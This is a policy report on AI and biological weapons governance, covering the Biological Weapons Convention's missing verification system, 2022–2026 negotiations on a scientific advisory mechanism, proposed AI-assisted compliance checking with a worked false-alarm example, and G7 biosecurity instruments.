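A complaint about AI-assisted weapons work would be especially hard to prove. Much of the evidence would be design files and records of how people used a model, probably stored on computers in the accused country. Neither article gives other countries a right to inspect them. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of a biological weapon at any member's request without waiting for the Security Council, but this power does not cover suspected design or production.

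Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, counts Article VII, on help for victims, among the treaty's "more obscure provisions". It requires states parties to provide or support assistance to a party that asks for it, if the Security Council decides that a violation of the treaty has put that party in danger. This duty applies whether or not the attacker used AI, but it may not cover a terrorist attack, which need not involve a treaty violation by any government. In 2011, states parties noted their willingness to help after an attack "by anyone", and said that emergency help could begin before the Council decides. Countries attacked by terrorists can therefore expect offers of help, but they may have no legal right to it.

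### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC has no verification system, meaning no agreed way to check that its parties are complying. Negotiations on a protocol that would have added one collapsed in 2001. The convention also lacks an organisation of its own. The treaty banning chemical weapons has one in The Hague with about 500 staff, including inspectors. The BWC has only an Implementation Support Unit within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, which had three posts until the 2022 Review Conference added a fourth.

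The unit prepares meetings, collects declarations and keeps a database of offers and requests for assistance. It also helps poorer countries take part. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that 33 experts from developing countries attended the August session through the unit's sponsorship programme, which five countries and the EU paid for. But the unit has no authority to inspect a laboratory, and its four staff could not also evaluate new AI models. The treaty has no standing science body to do this either. States parties rely on their own papers and on invited experts, who have no continuing mandate to assess AI or advise on it.

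Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, accepts that the treaty lacks institutions but says it played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. This is plausible, but the treaty's effect is hard to separate from other reasons armies may not have wanted these weapons.

The main substitute for verification is a set of annual declarations called confidence-building measures. Their purpose, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues in *BWC confidence-building measures*, is to increase confidence in compliance by making countries' biological activities more transparent. Review Conferences have called on every state party to submit them, but in practice they are voluntary. The following figures from Smith and colleagues cover the 189 countries that were then parties.

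| Declarations submitted | States parties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every year since 2020 | 60 | 32% |
| At least once since 2020, but not every year | 76 | 40% |
| Before 2020, but not since | 18 | 10% |
| Never, as of mid-2025 | 35 | 19% |

Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps more to staff shortages and high turnover than to political resistance. One official often has to collect information from the health, agriculture, defence and science ministries without having authority over any of them. Training and simpler forms could therefore raise participation without a new treaty.

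Even if every state party submitted the forms, they would reveal little about AI. The forms, which states parties last revised in 2011, cover subjects such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. They include no questions about biological AI tools, so a government could complete every form accurately without mentioning its most capable model. Nobody verifies the answers. The Working Group's 2025 draft proposes reviewing the forms, starting at the 2027 Review Conference, where states parties could add a question about these tools without amending the treaty.

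## Can the Biological Weapons Convention get a scientific body that keeps up with AI?

Governments have been negotiating a standing scientific body for the BWC since 2022. By early December 2026 they had agreed on most of its design but had not created it. The body would report once a year, so it could not judge each new AI model before release, but it could give nearly 190 governments a shared account of what AI can do in biology, which they now lack. Article XII of the treaty requires Review Conferences to take account of new science, but the last one was in 2022 and was in its first week when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

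### What the Working Group has to deliver

The 2022 Review Conference set up the Working Group, which is open to all states parties, to propose ways of strengthening the treaty. Its mandate, reproduced in the United Nations draft report of October 2025, covers seven topics, including science and technology, verification and national implementation. The group decides by consensus. The conference gave it 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025.

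In separate decisions, the conference also asked the group to design two permanent bodies: the science mechanism, and an assistance mechanism to organise international cooperation. It decided only to develop each body "with a view to establishing" it, so neither will exist until the Working Group agrees on recommendations and a later conference of states parties adopts them. Negotiators have kept the two designs closely parallel because some governments want equal prominence for both. A dispute about assistance can therefore hold up the science mechanism too.

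### How the science mechanism would work

The mechanism would have two permanent bodies and could add temporary ones. The table follows the October 2025 draft, with changes that delegates agreed in 2026.

| Body | Members | Meetings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each state party that wants to nominate one | Four days a year in Geneva | A broad review of the year's topics |
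| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts, whom the Review Conference appoints | Two three-day meetings a year in Geneva, plus informal online meetings | A yearly report with findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders | As needed, for a limited time | A report on one technical question |

The Review Group would let every country take part, while the smaller committee would do the closer analysis. Members of both would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Under the United Nations draft, the committee's members would come from research institutes, universities, biological companies and military organisations. AI companies are not on that list, although they hold much of the evidence about the newest models, but a temporary working group could invite experts from industry.

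The mechanism would advise governments but have no power to make policy. Three new full-time staff would support it, nearly doubling the BWC's four-person support unit. States parties would pay for the regular meetings through their compulsory contributions, and voluntary donations could help pay for temporary groups.

The experts would also work by consensus, but their reports would include minority views, so one dissenting expert could add an objection to a finding without getting the finding removed. Some delegates accepted in February 2026 that this would produce "some say this, some say that" reports, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Such reports would still be useful if they showed how many experts held each view and what evidence they had.

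### How a question about AI would pass through it

Suppose several governments want to know whether DNA suppliers' screening software can recognise toxins designed with freely available biological AI tools. Under the draft, the question would go through five steps.

1. **Choosing the topic.** The Review Conference sets broad themes, such as AI and biology. Governments or the experts themselves can then propose a specific question, which states parties approve.
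2. **First review.** The Review Group discusses the question at its yearly meeting, which normally takes place within 90 days of the annual Meeting of States Parties. It sends a written review to the Reporting Committee.
3. **Closer study.** The committee examines the question at its two meetings. If it needs specialists in protein design or AI, it can recommend a temporary working group. The group's members get 60 days' notice of its first meeting, unless they agree to start sooner.
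4. **Advice.** The committee writes up its findings and recommendations. States parties receive a report every year, and the Review Conference also receives a five-year compilation.
5. **Decision.** Any government can use the advice at once to change its own rules. A collective decision, such as a new understanding about screening, needs consensus, and some governments want only the Review Conference to take such decisions.

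If states parties approved a question in December 2028, the Review Group would discuss it by about mid-March 2029 and governments could have advice that December. A question that arose in January 2029 might not be approved until December 2029 or answered until December 2030. By comparison, Anthropic assessed three successive versions of its Mythos model for biological risk between June and November 2026.

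The order of the meetings could add to the delay. Under a compromise from August 2026, the committee's advice reaches governments through the Review Group, which normally meets earlier in the year than the committee. Unless the Review Group can approve the report in writing or meet again, governments might not receive the advice until the following year.

### The trial run in Trieste

Scientists have already tried this design, with AI as the subject. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, ran the exercise with the US National Academies and reported on it in *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. An online meeting in November 2023 served as the large, open body and narrowed the questions. On 27 and 28 February 2024, a smaller group met in Trieste, Italy, to act as the expert committee. The organisers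 invited 38 participants from 32 countries, along with 20 online observers.

Three researchers first briefed the participants on AI and the treaty, on uses of AI such as monitoring pests and disease in South Africa, and on the abilities and limits of language models and biological AI tools. After a general discussion, the participants split into two groups, which answered the same four questions about how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and how it could help or harm security. The groups then compared their answers.

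The participants concluded that language models and biological AI tools were highly relevant to the BWC. They considered protein design the most immediate concern, because the methods used to design drugs could also produce toxins. They suggested a temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists to study it. They also proposed a standing agenda item on AI and a primer for diplomats on the main tools, what they can do and what it takes to turn a digital design into a physical product. At the time, nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

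One of their findings soon went out of date, which is good evidence for yearly reporting. The participants listed as a limitation that protein design tools did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses, though they said that some limitations might ease. Nineteen months later, the Arc Institute and Stanford team reported working bacteriophage genomes that AI models had generated. If governments had first read the report at the 2027 Review Conference, the finding would already have been about two years out of date.

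The trial also showed that scientists from many countries can produce a useful technical report on AI after one online session and two days in person. A scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran was a rapporteur, and one from a US national laboratory was science adviser, so hostility between their governments did not prevent the work.

It provides much less evidence about the political side. The organisers chose the participants, whereas governments would nominate the experts on a real committee. The participants endorsed the report only informally and did not try to write recommendations, which is where disagreement would be most likely. They did record opposing worries that too much regulation could harm biosecurity and that controlling access to AI tools could restrict international cooperation. A real committee would have to advise governments on how to weigh these worries.

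### The deadlock of December 2025

The Working Group missed its target of finishing in 2025. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told delegates on 8 December that failure to agree that week would probably delay any new measures until 2028 at the earliest, as Guthrie (2025) reported. Delegates then went through a 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph and had reached page 8 after two days. They spent all the negotiating time on the fifth and last day on the assistance mechanism, and were at the top of page 21 when the session ended. By then they had agreed on about half of the text, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

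Guthrie thought a few delegations were holding up the rest. Russia spoke most often, and he could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was trying to use up the time. Iran kept bringing back ideas that no other country had supported. It also argued that new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect belonged under the Chemical Weapons Convention, not the BWC. Guthrie objected that if both treaties followed this logic, neither would cover technologies that combine biology and chemistry. Toxins designed with AI could fall into that gap.

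The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, began refusing amendments that only one country supported. "Consensus here is not a veto," he told the delegates. As a result, they had to postpone fewer paragraphs, but any one government could still block the final report.

The Meeting of States Parties the following week lasted one day. For the third year running, Russia objected to the terms on which observers could take part. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia, but without agreed rules of procedure the meeting could do little beyond setting dates. This is a bad sign for the science mechanism, because yearly advice would have much less effect if the yearly meeting could not discuss it.

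### The sessions of February and August 2026

The February session raised the agreed share of the text from about 60% to 75%. Delegates settled the size of the Reporting Committee, agreed to pay its members' costs from compulsory contributions, and adopted the 60-day notice for temporary groups. CBW Events reports that they could not agree on who may create such a group. Some delegates wanted to leave this to the Review Conference, which could mean waiting up to five years. Others preferred the annual meeting. Under a third option, the mechanism's chair would propose a group in writing, and it would go ahead unless a government objected. This would be fastest, but it would give every government a veto.

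At the start of the August session, several delegates refused to formally confirm paragraphs that delegates had already accepted in informal talks. Meyer asked what the point was of sending people to the informal talks. The pace then improved, and on 18 August he announced that delegates had formally agreed on 90.6% of the text. According to CBW Events, they had agreed on 93.5% of it, formally or informally, by the close on 21 August.

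These percentages make the negotiation look closer to success than it was. They measure how much text was agreed, and delegates had left the hardest political questions until last. All the agreed text is also provisional, so if the whole report fails, no government has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted.

### What governments were still arguing about

The August dispute that mattered most for AI was over how often the experts should report. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, records the exchange. Russia argued that Article XII assigns the review of science to the Review Conference, so the experts' reports should go there. Cuba and Iran also opposed sending them to the annual meeting. Britain replied that advice on emerging science would lose much of its value if governments considered it only once every five years. Panama pointed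 out that nobody expected assistance projects to wait five years for approval. Germany, Singapore and others also wanted yearly reports, and the United States proposed sending them to the annual meeting.

A small group led by Pakistan worked out the compromise the next day. Governments will get a report every year, and the Review Conference will consider the five-year compilation. This is a gain for those who wanted timely advice, but it doesn't settle what the annual meeting may do with a yearly report. Meyer had set aside the wider dispute over that meeting's powers and the role of consensus in the new bodies, and delegates had resolved neither by the end of the session.

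Niger wanted the scientific body's membership to achieve "equitable geographical representation", not just aim for it. Countries including Algeria, China, Iran, South Africa and Thailand supported the principle, and many delegations also wanted a reference to gender balance. The United States opposed both references and was the only delegation that refused to join a consensus. Much of the expertise on leading AI models is in the United States and China, so a committee chosen only for AI expertise would probably leave out most regions.

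**Conflicts of interest.** France, Canada, Australia, Germany, Britain and the United States wanted experts to declare any interest that might affect their impartiality. Canada called this routine in science, and the American delegate said a declaration would not necessarily disqualify an expert. Russia replied that governments should check their own nominees and that rivals could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. India suggested making the declarations voluntary. Meyer asked whether the person or the country would be to blame if an expert lied, and complained that the rule had "no teeth".

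The supporters had the better case on this point, even without a penalty. Many people with detailed knowledge of advanced AI models work for, or receive money from, the companies that sell them. Governments would need to know about these ties when they read the advice. CBW Events adds that a false declaration could damage an expert's reputation and future funding, which gives experts a reason to be honest.

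Delegates agreed that each Review Conference would decide whether to renew the mechanism. The only point left open on renewal was whether to add the words "by consensus". Review Conferences normally work by consensus anyway, so one government could probably end the mechanism after five years by refusing to renew it. Russia withheld formal agreement on several paragraphs about the mechanism until other governments accepted a disputed paragraph elsewhere in the report.

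Outside the science mechanism, delegations still disagreed about, among other things, sanctions, who may pay into the assistance fund, and a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China supports. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. In August, however, the United States stood alone on expert selection and was the only country to speak against allowing money from donors outside the treaty.

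### The December 2026 session and the 2027 Review Conference

The Working Group's tenth session, the last before its mandate expires, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and UNODA scheduled it to run until 11 December. By then the group had used 55 of its 60 working days and had no final report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He warned that AI and other advances were making it easier to obtain the means to develop such weapons. He also listed the treaty's gaps, starting with its lack of a permanent body to assess science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

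Guterres can draw attention to the talks but has no vote in them. The Meeting of States Parties, due on 14–16 December, has to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference whether or not the Working Group succeeds.

Even if the group adopts its report, the Review Conference must still approve the recommendations, and governments could reopen the text there. Meyer has urged delegates to find ways for the conference to put the recommendations into effect immediately. Otherwise, it might only start another process, whose results would have to wait for the next conference, in 2032. Governments would also have to fund the changes, and Guthrie cites estimates that the first phase of strengthening the treaty, including both new bodies, would cost two to three times the current BWC budget.

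If the group fails, the Review Conference could still take up the draft, because states parties can adopt whatever they agree on, but governments could withdraw every concession they had made. Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding" and governments would be back where they were in 2021. CBW Events finds it hard to see what the 2027 conference could then achieve, since many countries would not want to spend four more years on talks that might produce nothing. Some individual delegates already talk of moving the work to another forum, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

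States parties have rescued part of the work before. After the 2016 Review Conference failed to agree on a programme of meetings, it passed the task to the 2017 Meeting of States Parties, which adopted one for 2018–2020. That would be harder to repeat now, because every Meeting of States Parties from 2023 to 2025 dealt only with procedure.

### Would the body be too slow for AI?

NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that the treaty's future depends on whether the world can keep pace with biological innovation. The science mechanism could not do so on its own. Companies release new models within months of each other, while even an urgent question would need a mandate, money and usually 60 days' notice. The experts would also have no power to demand unreleased models or a company's test results.

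The Review Group would have four days a year for all of its topics, so AI would have to compete with other threats for time. Khotcholava (2026), for example, argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that the treaty must cover the full range of biological threats, including those to agriculture and materiel.

However, the answers to many of BWC members' questions change more slowly than AI models do. Diplomats need to know which parts of biological design AI has made easier, which parts still require a skilled laboratory, and whether DNA screening still works. Even a year-old answer to any of these questions would help, especially in countries with no AI testing institute of their own. The mechanism could leave tests of individual models to such institutes and use their published results.

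The quality of the questions may matter as much as speed. CBW Events points out that the way governments pose a question can shape the advice they get, and that experts may know important facts that the people asking do not. Only a handful of the diplomats in the room in February had taken the training on scientific advice offered before the 2022 conference. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes discussions that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has since held on the subject. Diplomats change posts every few years, so this kind of training would need to be repeated regularly.

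The experts might take one or two years to give their advice, but governments could take another five to reach a collective decision, and any one of them could block it. Letting the annual meeting act on the advice would therefore save more time than making the experts work faster. Governments could also let the Reporting Committee start a temporary group on its own authority, within a budget fixed in advance. The experts could then begin work on a new AI capability within weeks, and governments would still control every decision that followed.

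## Could AI help check compliance with the ban on biological weapons?

AI could help governments notice activity that needs explaining, but it could not show by itself that a country is making biological weapons. In September 2025 the United States proposed an AI system for verifying the BWC but has published few details since. The treaty has no inspectors who could follow up on the system's warnings. BWC members are separately negotiating over a new group on verification, which would need years to produce anything binding.

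### Why biological weapons are hard to verify

Nuclear inspectors can measure how much material enters and leaves a plant and investigate any shortfall, and chemical inspectors can do something similar. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) explains that this is much harder in biology because living organisms reproduce and die. A laboratory could declare one vial of bacteria, grow a large stock from it within days and destroy the stock before inspectors arrived, leaving only the declared vial in the freezer.

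Equipment is also weak evidence of a violation, because a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can produce a vaccine one month and a weapon the next. Small quantities can be dangerous, so a violator might need only one room in a legitimate institute. Because Article I bans agents according to their purpose, inspectors who find anthrax still have to work out why the laboratory keeps it.

Governments also disagree about what a verification system should check. At the August 2025 session of the Working Group, delegates broadly accepted that it should cover laboratories, production plants and pathogen collections. Some wanted it to check only prohibitions, such as the ban on possessing weapons, while others wanted it to cover Article X too, which promises peaceful cooperation. Governments would also have to decide how much doubt they can accept because, as CBW Events points out, doubling the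 budget for verification does not double confidence.

AI-designed agents add to the difficulty of checking compliance because a list of pathogens cannot include a newly designed virus. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls the traditional approach of pathogen lists and facility inspections "increasingly inadequate".

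### How the protocol talks ended in 2001

Governments have tried to set up compliance checks before. In September 1993, VEREX, a group of government experts, reported on 21 possible verification measures, some on site and some from a distance, and concluded that some would strengthen the treaty. A special conference in 1994 then created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Its draft would have required countries to declare relevant facilities, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations.

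In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said no changes could rescue it. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped, although several delegations wanted to continue. The same two objections apply to an AI system, which would work better the more confidential data it received.

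According to CBW Events, nobody has thoroughly examined the scientific and technical side of BWC verification since the 1993 report. The Ad Hoc Group's mandate still formally exists. The United Nations draft report records that when states parties created the Working Group in 2022, they stated that it did not "supersede, supplant or change" that mandate. A few delegations still want to build on the old texts, but fewer call for this than before.

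### What the United States has proposed

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would organise international enforcement of the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the declaration unexpected. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an article in The Trench by the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no accompanying plan.

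The proposal became broader in the following weeks. On 22 October the United States (2025) invited all countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcing, verifying and implementing the treaty. That phrase could cover almost any use of AI in biosecurity. Another US statement that month, however, still referred to a "U.S.-led AI verification initiative".

American officials gave their fullest explanation at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The United States' flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that AI could help countries fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks early, trace their source and improve synthesis screening. He mentioned verification in his final paragraph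 but did not connect it to AI.

Zanders, who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, writes that the speakers sidestepped questions about how to prepare AI for verification and make sure it works. When he published his article in January 2026, the United States had still not issued a concept note or working paper. It is not clear which countries, if any, have joined.

Russia welcomed the idea at once. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called it a "brilliant initiative" and said it would be good to formalise a renunciation of biological weapons internationally, according to *Russia supports Trump request to prohibit biological weapons*. Russia made no commitment by praising the idea, since there was no text to accept. In December, Russia blocked the agenda of the BWC meeting at which the Americans held their event.

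China responded less directly. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025) called a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance and welcomed concrete proposals "from all sides", but did not mention the American proposal. A Chinese policy paper that November called for a legally binding protocol, the kind of agreement the United States rejected in 2001.

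### What AI could do, and what data it would need

The best precedent for using data in this way is the UN inspection of Iraq in the 1990s, which did not involve AI. Inspectors found that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, and that its hospitals could have used only a small part of it. Iraq could not explain the difference and admitted in 1995 that it had run an offensive programme. The inspectors already had a reason to look at Iraq, and the Security Council had given them the right to demand answers.

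An AI system could make similar comparisons across many countries. Suppose a government declares a small animal vaccine plant. Trade records show that the plant buys five times as much growth medium as its declared output needs, satellite images show a new building with heavy security, and the plant's senior scientists have stopped publishing. Each fact has many innocent explanations, but together they would justify asking the government about them. The government might reply that the plant had won a large export contract.

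| Data | Possible warning sign | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Annual declarations | A missing facility, or an unexplained change | Many countries do not submit them, and nobody checks the answers |
| Trade and purchasing records | More equipment or growth medium than the declared work needs | Companies and customs agencies keep many details confidential |
| Scientific publications | A team suddenly stops publishing on a pathogen | Military and commercial laboratories publish little anyway |
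| Satellite images | New construction or unusual security | Images do not show what happens inside |
| DNA orders | Repeated orders for sequences of concern | Some suppliers do not screen, and records stay with suppliers or national authorities |

The gaps in the data are large. CBW Events reports that countries had submitted 117 declarations for 2025 by 9 December of that year. This was a record, but more than a third of states parties had still not submitted one. The gaps could also lead the system to flag open countries more often than the ones that most need checking, because it would have more material on countries whose scientists publish freely and whose companies disclose their purchases.

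AI could also help after an alleged attack, for example by comparing the agent's genome with known strains to narrow down where it came from. *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025) cites research by VERTIC, a verification research group, and King's College London, which found that microbial forensics, remote sensing and open-source analysis can all strengthen verification, but that no single measure can ensure compliance.

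### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent facilities, because violations are rare. For example, a system might monitor 10,000 facilities, of which 5 are violating the treaty. If it catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 5 violators and 100 innocent facilities.

- **True alarms:** 95% of 5 is 4.75, or about 5.
- **False alarms:** 1% of the other 9,995 is about 100.
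- **Total:** about 105 alarms, of which about 5 are true.

Fewer than 5% of alarms would therefore be correct, even though the system catches 95% of violators. It would also have about a 23% chance of missing at least one of the five. If there were no violators, it would still produce about 100 alarms, and that number would vary by about 10 between runs by chance. Governments therefore could not tell from the number of alarms whether anyone was cheating.

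A political body would find this kind of result harder to handle than a hospital, which can give patients a second test. Each alarm could become a public accusation against a government. About 100 of the accused facilities would be innocent, and the operators of the guilty ones could truthfully say that most alarms are false. Governments could also choose which alarms to publicise, and would probably begin with those against their rivals.

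A second check would help a great deal. Suppose inspectors visit every flagged facility, recognise 90% of the violators and wrongly suspect 2% of the innocent ones. Or suppose governments first use other evidence to pick out 500 higher-risk facilities, including four of the five violators, and run the AI system only on those. The table shows the effect of each step, assuming the inspectors' mistakes are independent of the system's.

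| Method | Facilities under suspicion | Real violators among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on all 10,000 facilities | 105 | 4.8 | 5% |
| AI on all facilities, then inspection | 6.3 | 4.3 | 68% |
| AI on 500 higher-risk facilities | 8.8 | 3.8 | 43% |
| AI on 500 higher-risk facilities, then inspection | 3.5 | 3.4 | 97% |

The strongest practical argument for using AI is that inspectors would make 105 visits instead of 10,000. But BWC members have not agreed to any routine inspections. Choosing the higher-risk facilities is also difficult because it means treating some countries with more suspicion than others. The fifth violator would also go unwatched. According to CBW Events, India proposed in August 2026 that any verification arrangements should apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner" to all states parties. A government whose facilities were on the higher-risk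 list could use that wording to object.

An easier second step would be to ask the government privately to explain. This would resolve many false alarms without an inspection or a public accusation. A guilty government could lie, but others could then compare its account with later evidence.

### Would governments trust the system?

Critics doubt that governments could trust a shared system. CBW Events asks whether its training data would include classified information, which could then leak, and whether anyone would trust results that the system's operators cannot fully explain. Some delegates also object to any use of open sources in verification. Russia, which has accused the United States of violating the treaty, would be especially suspicious of an American-led system.

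The example also assumes that governments know the system catches 95% of violators, but they could not easily measure this. Historians know of only a handful of large biological weapons programmes, most of them decades old, so developers would have few real cases for training and testing. A violator could learn which patterns set off alarms and avoid them, for instance by buying growth medium in small amounts through several companies.

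Supporters reply that AI can be useful without deciding whether states are complying. NTI welcomed the American announcement as "a promising step" and pointed to its own use of machine learning against nuclear proliferation. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* accepts that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, but argues that AI could build trust by improving how they collect, compare and interpret information. Lentzos similarly says that states must decide what verification is for before choosing the tools.

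The supporters are right about these modest uses. Governments would not have to trust a system that points to a public trade record or satellite image, because they could check the evidence themselves. Countries could also run their own systems on the same public data and compare the results, so they would not have to give secrets to a shared system. These replies do not answer the objections to the system that Trump described, because everyone would have to trust it.

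### The proposed verification group

The Working Group's draft report would create an open-ended working group (one open to every state party) on compliance and verification. As proposed in August 2025, the group would examine "concrete compliance and verification measures, including possible legally-binding measures", and consider their political, technical, legal and financial aspects. It could meet for 20 days a year at a cost of about $600,000, roughly 30% of the BWC's current annual budget, though verification itself would cost far more.

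The proposal has wide support. Bencini, the president of the 2022 Review Conference, said in August 2026 that putting verification back on the agenda had helped break a 21-year deadlock. But governments disagree about how the group should work. Some want it to take every decision by consensus, which others fear would give every member a veto. CBW Events notes that the countries in favor of consensus include some that have recently blocked it elsewhere in the BWC.

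The possibility of binding measures was still causing difficulty in August 2026. The United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding", and on 20 August the Dutch diplomat leading small-group talks listed it among the unresolved problems. The next day delegates agreed on almost all of the remaining text about what the new group would discuss, using wording from Article I. The Brussels Times reported that Guterres, in his message to the December session, included the lack of verification among the treaty's gaps.

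The group's conclusions would not be binding, even if the final text mentions legally binding measures. Governments would have to negotiate a separate agreement, which would apply only to countries that ratified it. CBW Events expects the 2032 Review Conference to consider the group's results, with full negotiations to follow if all goes well. Delegates have pointed out that a new BWC organisation would be a decade or more away even if negotiations began now.

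Governments could test AI much sooner. Several delegations have suggested practice inspections, which countries also ran during the earlier protocol talks. Volunteer countries could add invented violations to the records of a few real facilities, then count how many violations each competing AI system found and how many innocent facilities it flagged. This would give the new group measured error rates to discuss, though it would not show how well AI performs against a determined cheat.

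## What can the G7 do, and what has it done?

The G7 can pay for biosecurity projects in other countries, and most leading AI companies are based in its member states. In 2026 its digital ministers warned that malicious people could use AI to develop biological capabilities. But G7 leaders assigned specific AI tasks only to finance and cybersecurity officials, and no G7 group appears to be clearly responsible for AI-enabled biological risk.

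The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. France holds the presidency until the end of 2026, when the United States takes over.

### The G7's instruments

| Instrument | Who takes part | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summit | Heads of government, once a year | Joint statements that set priorities and give ministers tasks |
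| Ministerial tracks | Ministers for one subject, such as finance, digital policy or foreign affairs | Declarations, working groups and shared principles |
| Non-Proliferation Directors Group | Senior officials who work on weapons of mass destruction | Joint positions on treaties and weapons programmes |
| Hiroshima AI Process | G7 governments, plus companies and countries that choose to join | A code of conduct, and public reports by AI developers |
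| Global Partnership | 31 members, including many governments outside the G7 | Projects that individual members pay for |

None of these is legally binding, but a sentence in a leaders' statement still matters inside governments because officials can cite it when they ask for money or staff for a project.

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process during its 2023 G7 presidency. Its code of conduct asks developers of advanced AI, among other things, to look for ways their models could make biological weapons easier to develop. Since February 2025, developers have been able to publish reports on how they follow the code. According to the Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), 19 organisations submitted reports in the first round and 31 had done so by October 2026. A "friends group" of 69 countries and the EU supports the process, so its methods can spread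 well beyond the G7.

The reports are voluntary, and the companies write them themselves. They help outsiders compare how developers identify risks, but they are weak evidence that any model is safe. They are also poorly suited to many biological AI tools, because a university team that publishes its model for free has less reason to take part than a company with customers to reassure.

### How a commitment becomes a project

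Leaders of the G8, as the group was called while Russia belonged to it, created the Global Partnership in 2002 and pledged to raise up to $20 billion for it over ten years. The Partnership at first worked mainly to secure and destroy weapons left over from the Soviet Union. It now funds work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in many countries. A commitment usually becomes a project in four steps.

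1. **A political text names the problem.** In August 2025 the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2025) promised to reduce the risks of AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, partly through "threat-reduction programming under the Global Partnership".
2. **Experts compare needs and offers.** The Partnership's working groups bring together governments that have money and organisations that run projects. The International Science and Technology Center, one of those organisations, held separate talks with donors at the February 2026 meetings in Paris. ISTC (2026) expects some of the talks to lead to new projects.
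3. **A member decides to pay.** Each government chooses what to fund from its own budget, so a priority that all 31 members support can still go unfunded.
4. **An organisation does the work.** This may be an international body, a research institute or a company, usually together with the authorities of the country that receives the help.

Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) presents two projects, BioTracker and BioPREVAIL, as examples of the Partnership's work on new technology. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, uses BioTracker to analyse large amounts of data with machine learning and give early warning of biological threats. BioPREVAIL encourages companies to develop technology that makes high-containment laboratories easier to sustain in places with few resources. The paper gives no budget for either project and does not report how many threats BioTracker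 has detected, so it is hard to judge whether they were good value or whether members should pay for more projects like them.

A project on AI could work the same way. For example, Canada could pay a university to train regulators in several West African countries to check who is ordering synthetic DNA. The training would not need a new treaty or the agreement of all the other members.

### Did the promised biosecurity work take place?

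The directors' statement of August 2025 was mostly about nuclear weapons, Iran, North Korea and Russia's war in Ukraine. The directors also supported the BWC's proposed science and assistance mechanisms, and promised to carry out commitments on biosecurity through "cross-sectoral, expert-level work in high-priority areas". They did not name those areas, set a deadline or say who would do the work, so it would be hard to show that they had broken the promise.

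The closest public evidence that the directors kept their promise is the Paris meetings of 11–13 February 2026, which included the Partnership's Biological Security Working Group. ISTC lists the subjects as emerging risks, problems carrying out projects, coordination and future funding, and does not mention AI. The meetings may have been routine, since the Partnership was already holding working group meetings before the promise. Another session was due in November.

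The G7 non-proliferation directors published a statement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026. It is the only entry for that year in the G7 Information Centre's *G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Meetings*, but the list dates from April and omits the August 2025 statement, so it could easily be missing others. The available evidence shows that biosecurity officials met after the promise, but not that they worked on AI.

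### What the Global Partnership's experts recommended

The Partnership had already asked experts what to do about new technologies. Canada, which held the presidency in 2025, organised a three-day workshop that June with Wilton Park, a British government agency that hosts policy discussions. Specialists in weapons of mass destruction met people who work on AI, synthetic biology, quantum technology and 3D printing. Wilton Park reports that existing efforts were "siloed, opportunistic and/or ad hoc", and that little had been done to turn concern about these technologies into effective programmes.

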